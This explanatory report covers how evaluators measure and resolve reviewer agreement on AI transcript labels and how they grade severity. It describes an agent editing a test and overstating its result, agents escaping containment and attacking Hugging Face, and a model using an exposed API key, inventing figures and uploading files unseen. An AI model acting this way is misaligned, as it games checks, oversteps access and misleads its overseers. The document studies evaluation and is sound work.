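Gwet's model also fits some disagreements about transcripts poorly. It assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is right, so two confident raters can never disagree. But the reviewers who argued over the agent that edited a test were both confident and disagreed about what the instruction allowed. The model also assumes that unsure raters guess evenly between the labels, but a reviewer who has read 50 harmless transcripts in a row may well call a doubtful one harmless too.

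*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar coefficient when one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. Under that rule, evaluators would use AC1 for almost every kind of serious misbehaviour, since most transcripts don't contain it. These are also the cases where a reviewer can score highest without reading the transcripts. AC1 is a reasonable choice for measuring how often reviewers make mistakes, but kappa and the agreement on violations are more relevant to whether reviewers can pick out the dangerous transcripts.

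Either coefficient can mislead if a team publishes it alone. With two reviewers and two categories, the team can publish the four counts, from which a reader can work out every figure in the dispute. For designs with more reviewers, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises calculating and checking kappa for each category, because the overall figure can hide a poor result for one category. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, suggests that kappa has stayed popular partly because statistical software offered few alternatives.

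A team can also test its reviewers on a sample with extra suspected violations. This gives a steadier estimate of how well they agree on violations, but their kappa would probably be lower on an ordinary batch, where violations are rarer.

### Four recent studies

Published agreement coefficients for AI transcripts range from slightly below zero to about 0.8. The studies differ in too many ways for these coefficients to be used to rank the reviewers.

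*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate smartphones. At a risky moment, such as a payment screen, the agent proposes its next action, and a label records whether the action is safe, unsafe or neither. Two product operations workers who know mobile apps well labelled 198 of these outputs. They had a written protocol for what the agent may do without asking, and they did not see the model's name, the automated score or each other's labels. They agreed on 86.1% of the 158 representative outputs (kappa 0.781) and 85.0% of the 40 borderline outputs (kappa 0.748).

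For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to label single sentences from the visible reasoning of models that were going along with harmful requests. There were 16 categories, several of them easy to confuse. For example, a sentence noting that something is illegal counts as acknowledging the risk if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety" if harmful instructions follow. Two groups of four annotators worked on separate material. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for the first group, on 359 sentences, and 0.80 for the second, on 332.

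These values look high for such a fine-grained scheme. One reason is that annotators are less likely to agree by chance when there are 16 categories. In the full dataset, the most common category covers 39% of sentences, and chance agreement (Pe) is about 0.21. If the annotators' sentences had a similar mix, a kappa of 0.74 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 79%. The invented set with rare violations had slightly higher raw agreement, but its kappa was only 0.05.

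Kakkar and colleagues also selected their annotators, giving 12 candidates a labelling test and keeping the eight who scored above 60%. The annotators' material totals 691 sentences from 13 reasoning traces, the same size as the sample the researchers had used to build their categories. If it was the same sample, the annotators applied the definitions to the sentences used to develop those definitions, and agreement on new material could be lower.

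*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead used crowd workers to label conversations in which one AI agent tries to sway another, for instance to get a flawed proposal approved. The 247 workers labelled 300 transcripts, 53 of which went to two people each, and each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes. Workers first answered yes-or-no questions about the whole conversation, such as whether the agent had made a threat, and then judged whether individual findings from an automated scorer were correct. Pairs of workers agreed on 68% of the answers about whole conversations (kappa 0.27) and 76% of the judgements about the scorer's findings (kappa 0.14).

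| Question put to both annotators | Shared answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent try to persuade? | 53 | 58% | 0.17 |
| Did it express a threat? | 53 | 77% | 0.39 |
| Did it refuse an instruction? | 53 | 66% | 0.08 |
| Is this false-claim finding correct? | 108 | 77% | 0.01 |
| Is this self-report finding correct? | 42 | 81% | −0.04 |

The last two rows are real examples of the paradox. Annotators accepted 85% of the false-claim findings, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time, close to the actual 77%. AC1 for this row would be about 0.70. The near-zero kappa is still informative, because it means that when one annotator rejected a finding, the other was hardly more likely than usual to reject it too. The annotators may have been careless, or the findings may have contained too few mistakes for there to be much to agree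 about. With only 108 shared answers, it is hard to tell.

Kappa was low for persuasion because these annotators disagreed about what counts as trying to persuade, not because of the paradox. Chance agreement on that question was only about 50%, so AC1 would be almost as low as kappa.

The difference in agreement between experts and crowd workers may partly reflect their different tasks. The two product-operations workers each judged one action against an explicit rule, while the crowd workers read whole conversations about privacy law or software security and were told that they did not need to follow the technical details. The same crowd workers agreed more on threats than on refusals, so agreement depends on the question as well as the reviewers. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give both kinds of reviewer the same transcripts and rubric.

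### Before or after discussion

The meaning of an agreement score also depends on whether reviewers gave the labels before or after discussion. Reviewers often label transcripts separately, discuss their differences and then settle on final labels. Agreement on the separate labels helps predict how another trained reviewer would apply the same rubric, while agreement on the final labels mostly shows that the reviewers reached a consensus. If everyone adopts the group's conclusion, kappa is 1 however much they disagreed at first, and the conclusion may simply be the view of the most senior or most stubborn reviewer.

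Tang and colleagues calculated their agreement figures before a third expert settled the disputes. Kakkar and colleagues also had their annotators label independently before a joint review. But during that review they refined the definitions and added rules for hard cases, so their coefficients measure agreement under an earlier version of the rubric.

For *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three specialists in AI safety labelled the questions, reasoning and answers of models that work with images as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. They first labelled 50 samples independently, then discussed them until they agreed on every ambiguous case. The researchers "finally" calculated a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 on samples whose "conflicting initial votes" had split three ways. They do not say how many of these samples there were, or whether the labels used to calculate kappa came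 from before or after discussion.

Elsewhere in *GuardTrace-VL*, a "three-way split" means that three language models each chose a different level. If it means the same here, these samples were unusually hard, and the significance of the 0.74 depends on whether the specialists labelled them before or after discussing them, which the paper does not state. If they first labelled the samples separately, 0.74 is an impressive result, even if they had practised together on other samples. If they had already discussed these samples, it is little evidence of how consistently reviewers can apply the rubric. "Three-way split" could instead refer to the specialists' own first votes. In that case, no two specialists had initially agreed on any of the samples, Fleiss' kappa for those votes would have been −0.5, and the 0.74 must come from revised labels.

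The three levels also form a scale, but Fleiss' kappa counts all disagreements equally, whether two specialists differ by one level or one says "safe" and the other "harmful". A weighted coefficient would have shown whether the remaining disagreements were by only one level.

### Verbal labels for agreement

Xiang and colleagues describe their 0.74 as "substantial agreement", a term from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary, and other statisticians draw the lines elsewhere. Fleiss, for example, called values above 0.75 excellent. The two groups in *HarmThoughts* are both substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but would fall in different bands on Fleiss's.

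The choice of coefficient can also change how agreement is described. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For one pair and one disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757. On Landis and Koch's scale, the same diagnoses therefore showed moderate agreement by kappa and substantial agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's.

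None of these scales depends on how the labels will be used. A kappa of 0.7 may be good enough for comparing the average behaviour of two models over thousands of runs. The same kappa would be worrying where a single severe transcript could delay a release, because the decision may depend on who happened to read that transcript.

### Intervals and repeated runs

An agreement coefficient from a sample needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which transcripts the reviewers received. For the 40 borderline outputs in the smartphone study, the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.570 to 0.910. This interval is so wide that the borderline outputs may have been much harder to label than the representative ones, or no harder.

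The usual formulas assume that each transcript is independent evidence. This is often false in agent testing, because evaluators run the same task many times, as UK AISI did with its security puzzles. If a task run ten times has a vague instruction, reviewers may disagree about all ten transcripts for the same reason, and those ten disagreements provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose 100 transcripts come from ten tasks with ten runs each, and the reviewers agree on 80 of them. If the transcripts were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. To allow for the repetition, a statistician divides the number of transcripts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r measures how alike runs of the same task are. If r is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 100 transcripts give only as much information as about 18 independent ones, and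 the margin of error grows to about 18 points.

Tang and colleagues dealt with this by resampling their data many times, taking or leaving out all the outputs for a given risky moment together, and looking at how much kappa varied. Kakkar and colleagues give no interval. Their first group's 359 sentences came from only seven reasoning traces, and a sentence's label often depends on its neighbours, so the uncertainty is probably larger than it would be for 359 independent sentences.

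The choice of reviewers adds uncertainty too. In a second paper from 2008, *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, Gwet pointed out that the existing formulas accounted for the sampling of cases but not of raters. A confidence interval calculated with those formulas for two experts applies to other transcripts they might read, but not to a third expert, who might interpret the rubric differently.

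### Agreement on a mistake

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, one question asked whether the agent had offered to change its proposal at any point in the conversation. The automated scorer applied the question literally, but the annotators, working separately, consistently stopped counting offers once the other agent had rejected the proposal. Their reading may have been more sensible, but it differed from the written question, and a high kappa between two of them would not have revealed that.

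Selection and training can also lead reviewers to agree on wrong labels. A screening test written by the researchers favours people who read the definitions as the researchers do. If the researchers have misunderstood a behaviour, the people who pass will tend to share that misunderstanding and agree with one another. Two reviewers from the same profession may also miss the same problems.

Every coefficient described here is calculated from the labels alone, so none can show when reviewers have made the same mistake. If two reviewers believe an agent's closing message and neither notices that the agent edited a test, both label the run benign, and it counts towards their raw agreement. To catch such errors, a team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgement. It could compare the files before and after each run, or give reviewers some transcripts of runs in which it told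 the agent to cheat.

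## How is disagreement resolved, and when should it be left standing?

Reviewers A and B still disagree about the agent that changed a test to make it pass. Evaluators usually handle such cases by adjudication, a defined procedure that turns conflicting labels into one decision or records that none can be reached. Which procedure works depends on why the reviewers disagree. Rereading the transcript is enough if B skipped the turn that contains the edit, but it won't help if both reviewers have read every line and differ over what an agent may do with a vague request.

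### Four causes and their remedies

| Cause | How it could arise in the test-editing run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | B read the closing message but missed the edit | Point both reviewers to the passage |
| Missing information | Neither reviewer knows whether the function should return 10 or 12 | Obtain the specification or the history of the files |
| Ambiguous rubric | The rubric forbids "breaking a rule" without saying whether a rule can be unstated | Rewrite the definition and relabel the transcripts it affects |
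| Different values or expertise | A expects an agent to ask before touching a test, and B thinks a vague request leaves the choice to the agent | Record both views, and have someone with authority choose a rule if a decision requires one |

A table of labels shows that two reviewers disagree, but not why. A team can usually find the cause by trying the easiest remedies first. It asks both reviewers to cite the passages behind their labels, which exposes most oversights, and then supplies any missing facts. If the reviewers still disagree, each writes down the rule they are applying. If this shows that they read the same sentence in the rubric differently, that suggests the sentence is unclear. If they read it the same way and still disagree, the difference probably lies in their values or expertise.

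Expertise is the hardest of these to classify. Sometimes an expert just has information that the others lack. A software engineer may know that developers often update old tests, and once she says so, her colleagues can take it into account. The disagreement is harder to resolve when her opinion rests on years of practice that she can't easily put into words.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether matching the remedy to the cause of disagreement helps. Crowd workers rated the similarity of word pairs or the toxicity of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with 50 items in each task. Each worker marked the whole range of ratings they would accept instead of picking one point. The average width of these ranges gives an ambiguity score. The disagreement score measures how far the overlap between ranges falls short of what chance would produce for ranges of that width.

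Suppose two workers each mark a range on a scale from 0 to 1. If one marks 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.7 to 0.9, both are fairly sure, so ambiguity is low (0.2), but they contradict each other, so disagreement is high (0.2, where 0 is the level expected by chance). If they mark 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9, ambiguity is 0.7 and disagreement is −0.16, because they are unsure but don't contradict each other. With single ratings, the second pair could have picked 0.2 and 0.8 and looked as opposed as the first.

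Chen and Zhang tried two remedies, each with new workers. The first gave workers context, either the comment that the author was replying to or a sentence using each word. The second added general rules to the instructions. Separate groups had proposed these rules after discussing items on which they disagreed.

| Score and items | Remedy | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, most ambiguous 10% | Context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
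| Disagreement, most disputed 10% | Guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement, all items | Context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

Ten per cent of 50 items is only five. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to score less extremely when new people rate them, whatever the remedy. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because new workers also rated the same items under the other remedy, and the score did not fall significantly.

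The remedies helped less when used on every item. Context still reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose slightly in both tasks, an increase that was not significant by the researchers' standard. Guidelines had no significant overall effect on either score. One guideline said that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic, so the next worker still had to decide what is condescending. When Chen and Zhang simulated choosing a remedy for each item according to its scores, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but again not significantly. The experiment therefore supports matching remedies to causes for the worst cases, but leaves open whether doing so helps across a whole dataset.

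Transcripts are much longer than word pairs, but one piece of the study's advice still applies. When an item was both ambiguous and disputed, the simulation supplied context instead of moving to discussion, because earlier research had found that discussion can fail when context is missing. A and B should likewise see the function's specification before they meet to discuss their disagreement.

### Majority vote and weighted votes

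A majority vote is the easiest way to resolve disagreement. It works well when mistakes are occasional and independent, because two careful reviewers will usually outvote one who slipped, but it works badly when the evidence is hard to find. If one reviewer notices an edited test on turn 23 and two colleagues miss it, the majority label is wrong and doesn't record what the first reviewer found.

Reviewers A and B disagree, so a vote needs a third reviewer, whose opinion would decide the result. Adding a few more voters doesn't help much if qualified people are divided. If 60% of them would call the edit cheating, a randomly chosen panel of three would vote "cheating" 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree with each other 46% of the time.

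The margin of a vote is worth keeping. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at moments when their next action could be risky. Five LLM judges labelled each proposed action safe or unsafe, and the researchers compared the majority label with a human label that they treated as correct. The judges matched the human label in 37 of 38 cases when they were unanimous, but when they were split, the majority matched it in only 29 of 46 (63%), which on so few cases is not clearly better than tossing a coin. A dataset that stores only the majority label doesn't show which labels were unanimous and which were split.

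A team may want to give more weight to the votes of its more accurate reviewers, but nobody has the right answers to score them against. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this problem in 1979. It assumes that each transcript has one true category and that each reviewer has fixed error rates, such as the share of violations they miss and the share of benign transcripts they wrongly flag.

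The calculation usually starts by treating the majority labels as correct and estimating each reviewer's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each transcript is a violation. The new probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example, 20% of transcripts are violations. The method estimates that labeller A catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of benign transcripts, while labellers B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 30%. A labels one transcript a violation, and B and C label it benign.

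| | If it is a violation | If it is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transcripts | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that A says violation | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Chance that B says benign | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Chance that C says benign | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.0288 | 0.0196 |

The probability of a violation is 0.0288 divided by the sum of the two products, or about 60%, so A's vote outweighs the other two. If only 5% of transcripts were violations, the same votes would put the probability at 24%. In this example, when violations are that rare, a lone reviewer who reports one is probably wrong, even if that reviewer is accurate.

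The method also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, and it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts contain an edited test. B and C learned the rubric from the same colleague and call all 20 benign, while A calls them all violations. Everyone agrees that 10 of the other 80 are violations and 70 are benign. The calculation starts from the majority labels, so it estimates that A wrongly flagged 20 of 90 benign transcripts and that B and C made no mistakes. It therefore gives A's labels less weight and labels all 20 benign. If A was right, the method has missed two-thirds of the violations and rated the most accurate reviewer as the least accurate.

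In the original dispute, the method would favour whichever reviewer had agreed more with colleagues on other transcripts. That record is useful evidence if B may have been careless, but it is irrelevant to whether the user's instruction allowed the agent to edit a test.

### A senior adjudicator or a panel

Many teams pass disputes to one senior expert. This is quick, and one person is likely to treat similar cases alike. But that person's blind spots then become part of the reference labels, and nobody is in a position to notice them.

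Errors can survive adjudication, as a medical study shows. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist settled their differences. The researchers then compared an AI system's answers with these reference answers and found that they differed in 115 of 469 cases. When the haematologist re-examined those cases, she or he found that the system was right and the reference wrong in 11, and that both answers were defensible in another 39. Nobody re-examined the cases in which the system and the reference matched, so any errors they shared remained.

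The haematologist was also the only person to classify all 115 divergences. As a check, another oncologist, one of the original annotators, classified 46 of them without seeing the haematologist's classifications. The two agreed reasonably well (kappa 0.667), but some classifications still depended on who made them.

A panel that discusses a case can correct oversights and pool its knowledge. For example, a member who knows the code may quickly explain why a test expects a particular value. But if a member who labelled a run benign gives way only because a colleague who disagrees runs the team, the record will show a unanimous panel and that member will go on labelling similar runs as benign. Having members write down their labels before the meeting doesn't remove this pressure, but it does show who changed their label.

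### Structured adjudication

Structured adjudication is meant to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting social pressure. Reviewers first label independently and write down their reasons. They then exchange evidence and vote again, and the team records the outcome.

A and B first label the run without seeing each other's answers. A chooses "cheating" and cites the edit, while B chooses "not cheating" and cites the instruction.

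Each then writes down their reasons. B's are that the test could have been out of date and that the user had left the method to the agent. Separating these reasons helps because a team can check the claim about the test, but can't check the claim about the user's permission in the same way.

The reviewers then exchange evidence. A colleague who has not voted finds the specification, which shows that the test was right because the function should return the number of months in a year. B drops the first reason but keeps the second. B also notices that neither reviewer had labelled the agent's report that it had fixed the problem.

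They vote again, separately. Both now agree that the agent left the function broken and overstated the result in its closing message, but they still disagree about "cheating". The colleague records both sets of votes, the reasons, the new evidence and the remaining disagreement, and notes that it arises because the rubric doesn't specify where an agent's permission comes from.

Someone responsible for the rubric can now choose a definition, such as NIST's, which is based on the evaluator's intent, or AISI's, which is based on the task's scope and rules. The team then has to apply the new wording to every similar run, including those the reviewers had agreed on. Otherwise a run's label will depend on whether anyone disputed it.

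The procedure takes far more time than a vote, so few teams could use it for thousands of transcripts. A fluent written argument may also persuade a reviewer to abandon a correct judgment. The procedure cannot produce agreement where people's values differ, though reviewers who are tired of the case may pretend to agree.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar protocol on agents falsely accused of breaking correct work. The labels include whether the agent accepted the blame and how it used the evidence in its favour. The researchers fixed the definitions before drawing a sample of 60 runs, then put each run in a packet with the task specification and the full evaluation record. Two experts independently labelled every packet and quoted the message or tool call behind each label. They did not know which agent they were judging or what the automated judge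 had decided.

When the first two experts disagreed, a third saw both sets of reasons and the original packet, then made the final decision without a second vote. The protocol preserves the first two labels alongside that decision and requires the experts to relabel the affected runs if anyone revises a scoring rule.

The published results show that Mao and colleagues carried out the protocol. The first two experts agreed about the acceptance of blame in 90.0% of runs and about the use of evidence in 91.7%, leaving six disagreements about blame and five about evidence for the third expert. An LLM judge matched the expert labels for blame in 85.0% of runs and for evidence in 88.3%.

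### How much the procedure changes the result

Adjudication can considerably change a study's headline figure. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) collected 525 responses from three language models to questions about disability. One question asked how a blind person can cook an egg, and a harmful answer would be to tell the person to touch the hot pan. Two annotators from a group of four, all with experience of disability, labelled each response harmful or safe. They disagreed about 143 responses, of which a fifth rater then called 57 harmful and 86 safe.

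| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harmful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 67 | 382 | 17.5% |
| Count them all as safe | 67 | 525 | 12.8% |
| Use the fifth rater's labels | 124 | 525 | 23.6% |
| Count them all as harmful | 210 | 525 | 40.0% |

Kim and colleagues published the figures of 17.5% and 23.6%, and the other two rates follow from their counts. The 17.5% figure leaves out the disputed responses. The 23.6% figure is higher because it includes them, and the fifth rater found harm in 40% of them, more than twice the rate among the rest. The increase did not come from the fifth rater overturning labels on which the annotators had agreed. Leaving out disputed cases therefore made the models look safer than they do under the adjudicated labels, though the three models ranked in the same order either way.

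The four annotators had lived with disabilities, while Kim and colleagues describe the fifth rater's expertise as red teaming, the practice of probing systems for failures. Each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories close to their own experience. Agreement was lowest on responses categorised as pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). On such questions, expertise in red teaming doesn't obviously qualify someone to overrule a person whom the response describes. The materials did hide the model's name and who had given each label, so the fifth rater could not favour a model or a colleague.

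In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) compared two kinds of adjudicator on the same material. They divided chatbots' answers to medical questions into short sections. Annotators, who were medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers, checked each section for factual errors, and so did GPT-5. Adjudicators then examined 834 sections. On nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed with each other or GPT-5 had disagreed with at least one of them. Medical experts judged the sections from their training and experience, while fact-checkers looked for published evidence.

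Medical experts and fact-checkers, acting as adjudicators, gave the same answer in 73% of judgements. In 18%, only the medical expert found an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checker did. The difference affected GPT-5's measured performance. It caught 71% of the errors in the reference labels based on medical experts and 80% of those based on fact-checkers.

Adjudicators from the same group also disagreed with one another. Two medical experts who saw the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Agreement between the groups was 73%, which falls within that range, although the sections differed. Medical experts do seem readier to find errors, but much of the disagreement between the groups could have arisen between any two adjudicators. Cecil and Freedman also say that their design cannot separate slips, such as clicking the wrong button, from true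 disagreement.

Adjudicating the labels mattered more than who did it. The first annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. Measured against the unanimous labels alone, GPT-5 found five of the six, but only 2% of its flags were correct. Against either adjudicated set, 90% were correct. The 90% somewhat overstates GPT-5's accuracy, because its findings helped to choose the sections for adjudication. Even so, a team with only the unanimous labels would have concluded that almost all of GPT-5's flags were false alarms.

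The study also shows that the usual practice of adjudicating only when people disagree can miss errors that no reviewer noticed. GPT-5 alone had raised the possible error in 389 of the 834 sections, so a rule based on disagreement between people would have sent none of these 389 to an adjudicator. Teams can miss fewer errors by also adjudicating a sample of the transcripts on which reviewers agree.

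Adjudicators gave one judgement before reading the comments from annotators and GPT-5, and another afterwards. Some medical experts who had initially seen no error found one after reading a comment. The comment may have helped them correct an oversight, or it may have unduly influenced them, as Cecil and Freedman warn can happen. Because both judgements are recorded, later readers can find the cases where undue influence might have occurred.

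### Keeping the original labels

If an adjudicator's decision overwrites the original labels, nobody can later calculate how often the reviewers disagreed or try another way of resolving their disagreements. In AURA-Eval, three people labelled each item, and the researchers stored the final label separately and left the original labels unchanged. The records still show that all three people agreed on 165 of the 243 retained items, two agreed on 67, and each chose a different label on 11.

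Shang and colleagues started with 251 items and dropped eight. In four, the scenario was too ambiguous to contain a clear user request, and the researchers also removed these and similar scenarios from the benchmark. In the other four, more than one label was defensible for the agent's action or reasoning. Dropping such items makes sense when testing a rubric, but it would be riskier when counting misbehaviour, because runs that are hard to label may be borderline cases of misbehaviour.

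The cause of a disagreement is also worth recording. In the myeloma study, the oncologists agreed outright on 65.2% of 500 questions, and the haematologist sorted the remaining disagreements into five classes. Another 143 questions (28.6%) stayed in the study after adjudication, and 6.2% were excluded.

| Class of disagreement | Share of the 143 adjudicated questions |
|---|---|
| Interchangeable or equivalent answers | 39.2% |
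| Clinically insignificant | 36.4% |
| Clinically significant | 8.4% |
| Other | 16.0% |

The oncologists' answers look more reliable in this breakdown than in their raw agreement. Two-fifths of the adjudicated disagreements were between answers that meant the same thing, and only 12 were clinically significant. Evaluators of AI systems could sort disputes about transcripts the same way. A dispute over whether to call a run "hard-coding" or "reward hacking" may not affect a release, but one over whether the agent used stolen credentials probably would. Sorting disagreements also takes judgement, however, and in the myeloma study the person who had settled them also sorted them. Moll and colleagues had a second oncologist check the classification of the AI system's errors, and disagreements between reviewers would benefit from the same check.

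### One answer or several

There are practical reasons to require a single label. A developer has to decide whether to release a system, and a finding that only some reviewers support is hard to act on. Letting disputes stay open is also easy to abuse, because a company that dislikes a finding could say that reasonable people disagree about it and so leave it out of the count. Requiring a decision also makes someone responsible for it.

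Defenders of label distributions, which record the full spread of reviewers' answers, reply that a single label can erase legitimate views. Their argument is best known from judgements of offensive or unsafe speech. DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a dataset of 1,340 conversations with more than 2.5 million safety ratings from large and varied groups of people. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that DICES treats differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. If most raters find a remark harmless but most members of the group it describes do not, a majority label hides the group's view, which the developer needs to know.

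Different answers do not always reflect different sincere views. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that more work is needed to separate differences in sincerely held beliefs from noise caused by rater error, poor task design or low-quality items. DICES also has far more raters than a pre-deployment review can expect. If two experts disagree about a transcript, that shows it is contestable but gives almost no information about how opinion is divided.

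*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) identifies the form of the question as another source of distortion. It calls a rating task indeterminate if more than one answer can be correct. When reviewers must choose one answer, those who find more than one reasonable still have to pick, and the data don't show that they found the others reasonable too. The paper therefore distinguishes three sources of variation in ratings: real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of the forced choice.

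The forced choice can reverse a majority without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nobody makes careless mistakes. Let c be the share of reviewers who accept only "cheating" for the test-editing run, b the share who think either label reasonable, and f the fraction of this undecided group who pick "cheating" when they have to choose. The share of "cheating" labels is then

c + f × b

If 30% of raters accept only "cheating" (c) and 40% accept either label (b), the other 30% accept only "not cheating". "Cheating" gets 40% of the votes and loses if the fraction of b who pick it (f) is a quarter, but gets 60% and wins if f is three-quarters. A small change in the wording, such as a request to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, might shift f by that much.

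Guerdan and colleagues propose asking reviewers for every label they consider reasonable. In the example, 70% would accept "cheating" and 70% would accept "not cheating", which describes their opinions better than either majority. Alternatively, a team can add a "maybe" option and tell reviewers to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The researchers also compared ways of choosing a judge from five commercial language models that rated the toxicity of text. The usual way is to pick the model that agrees best with a single human label per item. This selected a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several correct answers.

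Their framework also shows how a team can keep the spread of ratings and still reach a decision by setting a threshold, such as treating text as toxic if at least half of raters would call it toxic. Guerdan and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a matter of policy. Half may be reasonable for a mild fault, but a developer might investigate an action that could cause severe harm if even a fifth of qualified reviewers see a violation. A majority vote also applies a threshold of one half, often without anyone having decided that half is right for the behaviour in question.

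The case for distributions is stronger for some labels than for others. It is weak for facts. If reviewers disagree about whether the agent edited the test, checking the file will settle who is right. The case is strong for labels such as "demeaning", which partly describe how the people concerned react. "Cheating" falls in between because it combines a fact with a rule that someone has to choose.

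A disagreement about a transcript is worth leaving open once the reviewers have seen the same evidence, the rubric allows both readings, and each can give a reason that the other finds defensible, even if unpersuasive. The developer may still be able to decide whether to delay the release. Suppose reviewers agree that 6 of 100 runs were cheating and disagree about another 8, so the rate is between 6% and 14%. The disputed runs don't affect the decision if company policy is to delay a release at 5% or at 20%, but they do if the limit is 10%. In that case, someone has to choose a rule for all eight, preferably without knowing which choice would allow the release, and record their name and reasons next to the original labels.

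## How is the severity of a behaviour classified?

After labelling a behaviour, for example as cheating, reviewers often add a severity level, which places it on an ordered scale of seriousness. The first label alone doesn't tell the developer how much the behaviour matters, because "cheating" covers both an agent that edits a test in a throwaway folder and one that uses stolen credentials against another company. Annotators in *DisaBench* agreed only moderately about severity, so the severity label needs its own reliability check.

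The severity of a behaviour can change while its overall rate stays the same. In the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the main model in the July 2026 attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more significant cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. These cases were probably a small part of the total, since OpenAI plotted them on an enlarged axis.

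Some published results cover only the serious cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for "higher-severity" misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Minor flags may not have fallen, and the comparison might change if OpenAI set a different threshold for higher severity.

### What makes a behaviour severe

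Reviewers can consider the harm a behaviour caused, the harm it could have caused, how many people or systems it reached, and whether anyone can undo it. They can also consider whether the agent had permission and whether it hid what it did.

Medicine has scales that separate actual from potential harm. One well-known index comes from NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors. *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events* gives the index's lowest categories, and *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a slightly modified version of the highest ones.

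| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | An error reached the patient but caused no harm |
| E | Temporary harm |
| F | Temporary harm that required care or a longer hospital stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed life-saving intervention within an hour |
| I | Death |

Even this order involves a judgement, because needing resuscitation (H) ranks above permanent harm (G), although a resuscitated patient may recover fully.

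The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that distinguishes incidents from hazards. An AI-generated note in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) justifies the label "AI incident" on the grounds that harm had already occurred. Harm is easy to point to after an attack, but evaluators also have to grade behaviour before it causes any.

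OpenAI's timeline shows how the severity of an event can depend on the scale used. Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory, an internal software repository, on 20 April. By 12 May they were using it as a message board, and on 26 May they wrote a file to Hugging Face's site, more than six weeks before the attack. Writing that file was trivial on a scale of actual harm, but it could rank near the top on a scale of authorisation or potential harm, because the agents were not supposed to have direct internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI adds that it has the benefit of hindsight, which is fair, since agents also do many odd things that never lead to an incident.

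Reach and reversibility affect how much of the harm anyone can repair afterwards. A team can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall data that strangers have downloaded. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company's monitor might not stop an agent until after it has completed a harmful action, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action.

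Two cases from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* show how unauthorised action and concealment can make a small task more serious. In one, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county found an exposed API key, which works like a password for software, and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source. In the other, a model correctly answered a question about lakes, then uploaded a file to the internet without the user's knowledge so that it could cite it. The upload was harmless because it only listed lakes, but the same behaviour could be disastrous with a client's medical records.

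As with "overselling", reviewers can grade concealment without deciding what the model intended. Concealment makes other harm worse, because people can't repair damage they don't know about.

### Three ways to set a level

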